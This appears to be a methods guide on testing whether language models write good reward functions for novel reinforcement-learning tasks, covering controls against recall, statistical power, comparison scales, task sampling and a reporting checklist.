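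Automated reward search is older than language models. *A Bird's-Eye View* describes a 2009 method that trained an agent on every reward in a fixed grid of values for features such as the agent's hunger and thirst.

A random search could do well on the marked-tile maze. Suppose the variables include the positions of the agent, key, tile, door and goal. These form ten pairs, and the new rule depends on one of them, the key and the tile. If each of 16 candidate rewards adds a bonus for when one randomly chosen pair coincides, there is an 81% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁶) that at least one candidate uses the right pair. The rest of the reward also has to be right, but finding this term is little evidence of a language model's ability if a random search would usually find it too.

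The two searches need the same number of trained agents, the same episodes per agent and the same variables. *Beyond Scripted Search* (2026) compares methods that all use a language model and gives each the same budget of 72 or 128 rewards, depending on the type of task. A comparison at only one budget may still mislead. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, compared three search strategies on five optimisation tasks. On one task, the strategy that looked worst with a single starting run was the best with forty. The experimenter should therefore compare the searches at several budgets. A related study, *ELMER* (2026), used a program that edited code mechanically as a control. At a fixed budget, a language model that proposed changes in words searched more efficiently than this program.

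Agents without shaping should get as many training episodes as the whole reward search used. When Wang and colleagues gave unshaped agents 4,500 episodes on the 8-by-8 DoorKey, the same number their refinement method used, success rose only to 4.7%. The learning algorithm also matters. *A Bird's-Eye View* deliberately used a modest one on Meta-World because a stronger one solves several of the tasks with almost any reasonable reward.

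The name-only prompt should keep the variables and the list of actions so that the model can still write working code. If the model rewards dropping the key on the tile without having read the rule, the task may have leaked into its training data, or a variable name such as `tile_pos` may have suggested the idea. A poor reward doesn't prove that the model failed to recognise the task, since models have recognised MiniGrid even after researchers relabelled its objects.

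If a model was trained before the task existed, its training data can't include information about the task. If that model writes rewards as good as a newer model's, a leak isn't needed to explain the newer model's success.

### Comparing the gains

With these controls in place, the experimenter can ask how much less the model's shaping helps on the new task:

drop = (shaped − unshaped on the familiar task) − (shaped − unshaped on the new task)

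The figures below are invented, although the familiar row is close to Wang and colleagues' result on DoorKey.

| Task | Unshaped | Shaped | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 2% | 58% | 56 points |
| New | 5% | 40% | 35 points |

The drop is 56 − 35 = 21 points. Subtracting the unshaped scores removes what the agents could learn without shaping. The remaining 21 points could reflect lost recall, a rule that is harder to understand, or a maze in which shaping has less effect.

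Scores near 100% distort the comparison. On the 5-by-5 DoorKey, unshaped agents already succeeded 99.8% of the time, and one-shot rewards lowered that to 85.3%, a change of −14.5 points. If that maze were the familiar task, subtracting the 35-point gain on the new task would give a "drop" of about −50 points. The model would then seem far better at new tasks than at familiar ones.

A task that is too hard distorts the formula's result in the other direction. In BlockedUnlockPickup, a MiniGrid task in which the agent must move a ball out of the way before unlocking a door, no method that Wang and colleagues tried got above 1%. Their hand-written reward gained 98 points on the 8-by-8 DoorKey and less than 1 point on this task. The formula counts this as a drop of 97 points, but that isn't evidence that the people who wrote the reward had memorised DoorKey.

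Comparing against the hand-written reward can correct for some of this. Suppose the hand-written reward reaches 100% on the familiar task and 70% on the new one. The model's reward then achieves 57% of the hand-written reward's gain on the familiar task (56 of 98 points) and 54% on the new one (35 of 65). Nearly all of the apparent drop came from the new task being harder. These shares become unstable when the hand-written reward barely helps. On KeyCorridor it gained only 17.5 points, so the refined rewards, which gained 75, would score 429%.

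Another option is to compare odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, model the logarithm of the odds, partly because methods that treat yes-or-no results as normally distributed mislead near 0% and 100%. The choice of scale can reverse a conclusion. A rise from 50% to 90% is larger in percentage points than a rise from 5% to 40% (40 versus 35), but it multiplies the odds by 9 rather than nearly 13. The experimenter should therefore choose the scale before seeing the results.

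### How many rewards does the test need?

More than most studies have used, because a language model's rewards vary so much. On the 8-by-8 DoorKey, Wang and colleagues found that success varied between generated rewards with a standard deviation of 47.5 points. If the same is true of both tasks in the comparison, the average over ten rewards has a standard error (its typical distance from the true average) of

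47.5 ÷ √10 ≈ 15.0 points.

The errors of two independent averages combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives this formula for comparing two language models, but recommends a more precise paired version when both models answer the same questions. Here the rewards for the two tasks are separate samples, so the simpler formula applies. The standard error of the difference is therefore

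√(15.0² + 15.0²) ≈ 21.2 points.

The unshaped scores add almost no uncertainty if they vary as little as they did on DoorKey, where the standard deviation was 1.1 points. With ten rewards per task, the hypothetical drop of 21 points has a standard error of 21.2 points and a 95% interval from about −21 to 63. Because the interval includes zero, the experimenter couldn't tell whether the new task had made any difference.

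The number of rewards needed depends on the smallest drop worth detecting. Suppose that is 20 points, and the experimenter wants 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a drop of that size if it exists. At the usual 5% level, the observed drop has to exceed 1.96 standard errors. For that to happen in 80% of experiments, the true drop has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, because 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its mean. With n rewards per task, the standard error is 47.5 × √(2 ÷ n), so

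20 = (1.96 + 0.84) × 47.5 × √(2 ÷ n)

n = 2 × 47.5² × 2.80² ÷ 20² ≈ 89 rewards per task.

With only ten rewards per task, the same calculation gives a 16% chance of detecting a real 20-point drop.

Both figures rely on a normal approximation. Individual rewards are far from normally distributed, since most work either nearly always or hardly ever. Averages over 89 rewards should be close to normal, but averages over ten are less so. The standard deviation of 47.5 points is also an estimate from only ten rewards, all written by one small model. Claude Opus 5, given a fuller prompt, wrote DoorKey rewards with a standard deviation of 28 points. If the new task had the same spread, 31 rewards per task would be enough.

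Results from small samples can vary widely. Wang and colleagues' refinement method averaged 87% on KeyCorridor over ten runs. When they repeated the experiment with the same default settings but only three to five runs each time, it averaged 71%, 55%, 53%, 40% and 35%.

It may seem cheaper to train more agents on one reward, but this doesn't measure the variation that matters. With n rewards and m training runs on each, the variance of the average is

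(variance between rewards) ÷ n + (variance between training runs) ÷ (n × m).

Increasing m shrinks only the second part. When Wang and colleagues retrained agents on a single DoorKey reward, the standard deviation was 0.3 points. Training a hundred agents on one reward would therefore still leave the model's average reward with a standard error of about 47.5 points, while training one agent on each of ten rewards would reduce it to 15. Miller likewise points out that asking a model the same question repeatedly can't make up for having too few questions. Extra training runs would help more on tasks where training is erratic, such as the one-legged Hopper robot.

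The error bars in some papers therefore show how reliably one selected reward trains an agent, not how often the method finds a reward that good. Liu and colleagues, for example, ran their whole method three times per task, kept the best reward and trained five agents on it. Their error bars show the spread among those five agents.

Writing 178 rewards costs little, since Wang and colleagues estimate that 466 requests to three models cost $9.49. The main expense is training, which takes 3,000 episodes per reward. The experimenter can apply the sign test to every reward and, if necessary, train agents on only a random subset.

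### Why is a misleading task stronger evidence?

A success is strong evidence for transfer only if recall would probably have failed. The *likelihood ratio* measures the strength of the evidence. It is the probability of the result under one explanation divided by its probability under the other. All the probabilities below are invented.

| New task | Success if the model transfers | Success if it only recalls | Likelihood ratio |
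|---|---|---|---|
| Old reward is little help | 0.8 | 0.3 | 2.7 |
| Old reward misleads | 0.7 | 0.05 | 14 |

If the two explanations seemed equally likely beforehand, a success on the first task raises the probability of transfer to 73%, and a success on the misleading task raises it to 93%. Success on the misleading task is better evidence even though a model that transfers is slightly less likely to succeed on it.

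A failure lowers the probability of transfer to about the same level on both tasks: 22% on the first, where the probability of failure is 0.2 with transfer and 0.7 without, and 24% on the second, where it is 0.3 with transfer and 0.95 without. Making a task misleading therefore makes a success more convincing, but not a failure.

The ratio of 14 depends heavily on the 0.05 probability that recall would succeed. If that probability is 0.15, the ratio falls to 4.7. Training agents on the published reward helps to estimate it, so this is perhaps the most useful control on the list.

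Reward search also weakens the evidence. A model that succeeds 5% of the time by recall has a 56% chance of at least one success in 16 independent attempts, while a model that transfers is almost certain to have one. The ratio between the two models' chances of success drops from 14 with one attempt to about 1.8 with 16. A one-shot success on a misleading task can therefore be better evidence of transfer than a higher score after search.

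Recall and transfer can both contribute to the same result. A model might recall the DoorKey milestones and then work out the one change the tile requires.

### From one task to new tasks in general

With 89 rewards per task, the experimenter can learn a good deal about the marked-tile maze. Assuming that the result also holds for new tasks in general is a mistake that psychologists have known since the 1970s as the *language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*. In their version, an experimenter tests people on a particular set of words, finds a reliable effect and claims it holds for the whole language, though it might not have appeared with other words. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) applies the same warning to claims about what GPT-4 can do.

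The solution is to treat tasks as a sample too. *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019) points out that this works as long as the researcher could have chosen other tasks, even if the tasks weren't drawn at random from all possible ones.

Suppose the true drop varies between task pairs with a standard deviation of 15 points (an invented figure), and the experimenter can test at most 90 rewards for familiar tasks and 90 for new ones.

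| Design | Variance from tasks | Variance from rewards | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pair, 90 rewards per task | 15² = 225 | 2 × 47.5² ÷ 90 ≈ 50 | 16.6 points |
| Ten pairs, 9 rewards per task | 15² ÷ 10 = 22.5 | 50 | 8.5 points |

Using ten pairs halves the standard error without any extra rewards. With a single pair, the standard error would be at least 15 points no matter how many rewards were used.

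The ten tasks have to differ enough that the same prior knowledge doesn't help with all of them. Ten layouts of the marked-tile maze share one rule, and a model that knows about pressure plates has the same advantage in all of them. RF-Agent's two new goals have a similar limitation because they use the same robot. Miller shows how much such overlap can matter on a reading test with several questions about each passage, where treating the questions as independent made the standard error look a third of its true size.

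Hardy and colleagues found something similar when they studied how reliably benchmarks rank models as agents. Adding any number of similar tasks would improve reliability by at most about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, because much of the uncertainty came from the software around each model. But spreading the same number of tasks over nine varied benchmarks raised the projected reliability of rankings across different kinds of task from 0.44 to 0.75.

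Testing several tasks helps only if the experimenter reports all of them. Suppose there is no real drop, and the experimenter tries five pairs of tasks with ten rewards per task, then publishes only the pair with the largest drop. The highest of five random errors averages 1.16 standard errors, so the published drop would average about 25 points. If the experimenter instead discarded tasks the model failed, calling them "unclear", the published drop would tend to be too small. An experimenter can safely exclude a task before querying the model, for example because agents can't learn it from the hand-written reward.

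Researchers who develop a method on some tasks face the same problem. *A Bird's-Eye View* tuned a new method on four tasks and confirmed that its ranking held without those tasks, and without three others used during development. It also tested 30 design choices, many from earlier papers, and only four clearly helped across tasks. Statistical corrections for multiple comparisons have to cover everything the experimenter tried. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, applies its corrections to every pair of models, not just those a user might prefer to report.

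### Does a good reward writer make a good planner or agent?

A model that writes good rewards for new tasks may still be poor at planning or acting in them. The marked-tile maze can test all three skills, but each requires the model to get something different right.

| Role | What the model produces | What it must get right |
|---|---|---|
| Reward writer | Code that scores each step | A positive reward for dropping the key on the tile |
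| Planner | An ordered list of steps | "Put the key on the tile" comes before "open the door" |
| Actor | Each move, or a program that chooses the moves | Facing the tile and dropping the key at the right moment |
| Judge | A verdict on each step | Dropping the key on the tile counts as progress, and dropping it elsewhere doesn't |

The first two roles overlap. A model that writes the adapted potential has worked out the order of the main steps, so its success is some evidence that it can plan at that level. It is little evidence that the model can act, because the agent learns the individual moves by itself over thousands of episodes.

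In *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*, Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues (2024) found that language models were much better at providing rewards than at choosing actions. They tested web tasks, the word game Wordle, NetHack and a robot arm. Agents trained on rewards learned from the preferences of smaller open models did well in all four. When GPT-4o chose the actions itself, it did as well only on the web tasks. It was also poor at predicting what would happen next, even when it only had to choose between the true next observation and a random one. Current models act much better, as the ARC-AGI-3 scores show, but acting and providing rewards needn't improve together.

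A model can also act well by writing a program. In *When are LLMs Sufficient Policy Optimizers for Sequential RL Tasks?*, Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill (2026) had Gemini 3 Pro write a policy as code and revise it after seeing the results. They tested it on five randomly generated grid worlds to limit how much it could rely on recalling familiar tasks. The model's programs matched the best standard learning algorithms, although both failed on the same two worlds. The programs estimated from experience how the world worked, then ran a textbook planning method, such as Dijkstra's algorithm for shortest paths. The model therefore benefited from knowing a general method, but didn't need to know the particular world beforehand.

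The same approach did worse than standard algorithms on simulated robots that need a force for each joint. A language model that writes rewards doesn't have to supply those forces. In Ma and colleagues' test, a simulated humanoid trained with GPT-4's reward ran faster than one trained with the official reward.

Memory also helps an actor and a reward writer differently. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill found that the model had copied a maze layout from public documentation, so they replaced the maze with their own. A new layout can therefore be a reasonable test of an actor, which has to choose a route, but it barely tests a reward writer.

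Language models that judge an agent's steps also need their own test. In *Assessing the Zero-Shot Capabilities of LLMs for Action Evaluation in RL*, Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2024) asked language models whether single steps in a key-and-door game achieved a sub-goal, and compared the answers with a person's. They assumed that the models already knew MiniHack, the game's public library, and they didn't train any agents. They also balanced their 256 steps so that each sub-goal appeared equally often, whereas in real play almost every step achieves no sub-goal. A judge that wrongly credits 1% of steps would give about six false rewards in a 640-step episode, compared with two real ones for picking up the key and unlocking the door. Good answers on the balanced set therefore wouldn't show whether an agent could learn from such a judge.

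### A reporting checklist

A report on a new-task test should include:

- **Claim:** the role tested, the predictions and the scale for comparing gains, all recorded before the first query.
- **Novelty:** when the task was created, the closest published tasks, and everyone who received a copy.
- **Models and prompts:** exact versions, knowledge cut-offs, query dates, and full prompts with every variable the model could see.
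- **Rewards:** every reward the model wrote, including first attempts and code that didn't run.
- **Sample sizes:** the number of tasks, rewards per task and training runs per reward, as three separate figures.
- **Controls:** results on both tasks with no shaping, a hand-written reward and the published reward, plus the name-only prompt and the older model.
- **Gains:** the drop with its 95% interval, in points and as a share of the hand-written reward's gain.
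- **Search:** the total number of agents and episodes, results at several budgets, and the score of a search without a language model.
- **Final scores:** results from newly trained agents, not the scores that selected the winning reward.
- **Success measure:** how the code decides that an agent has succeeded, and what people saw when they watched it.
- **Omissions:** every task tried and dropped, with the reason and whether the model had already attempted it.
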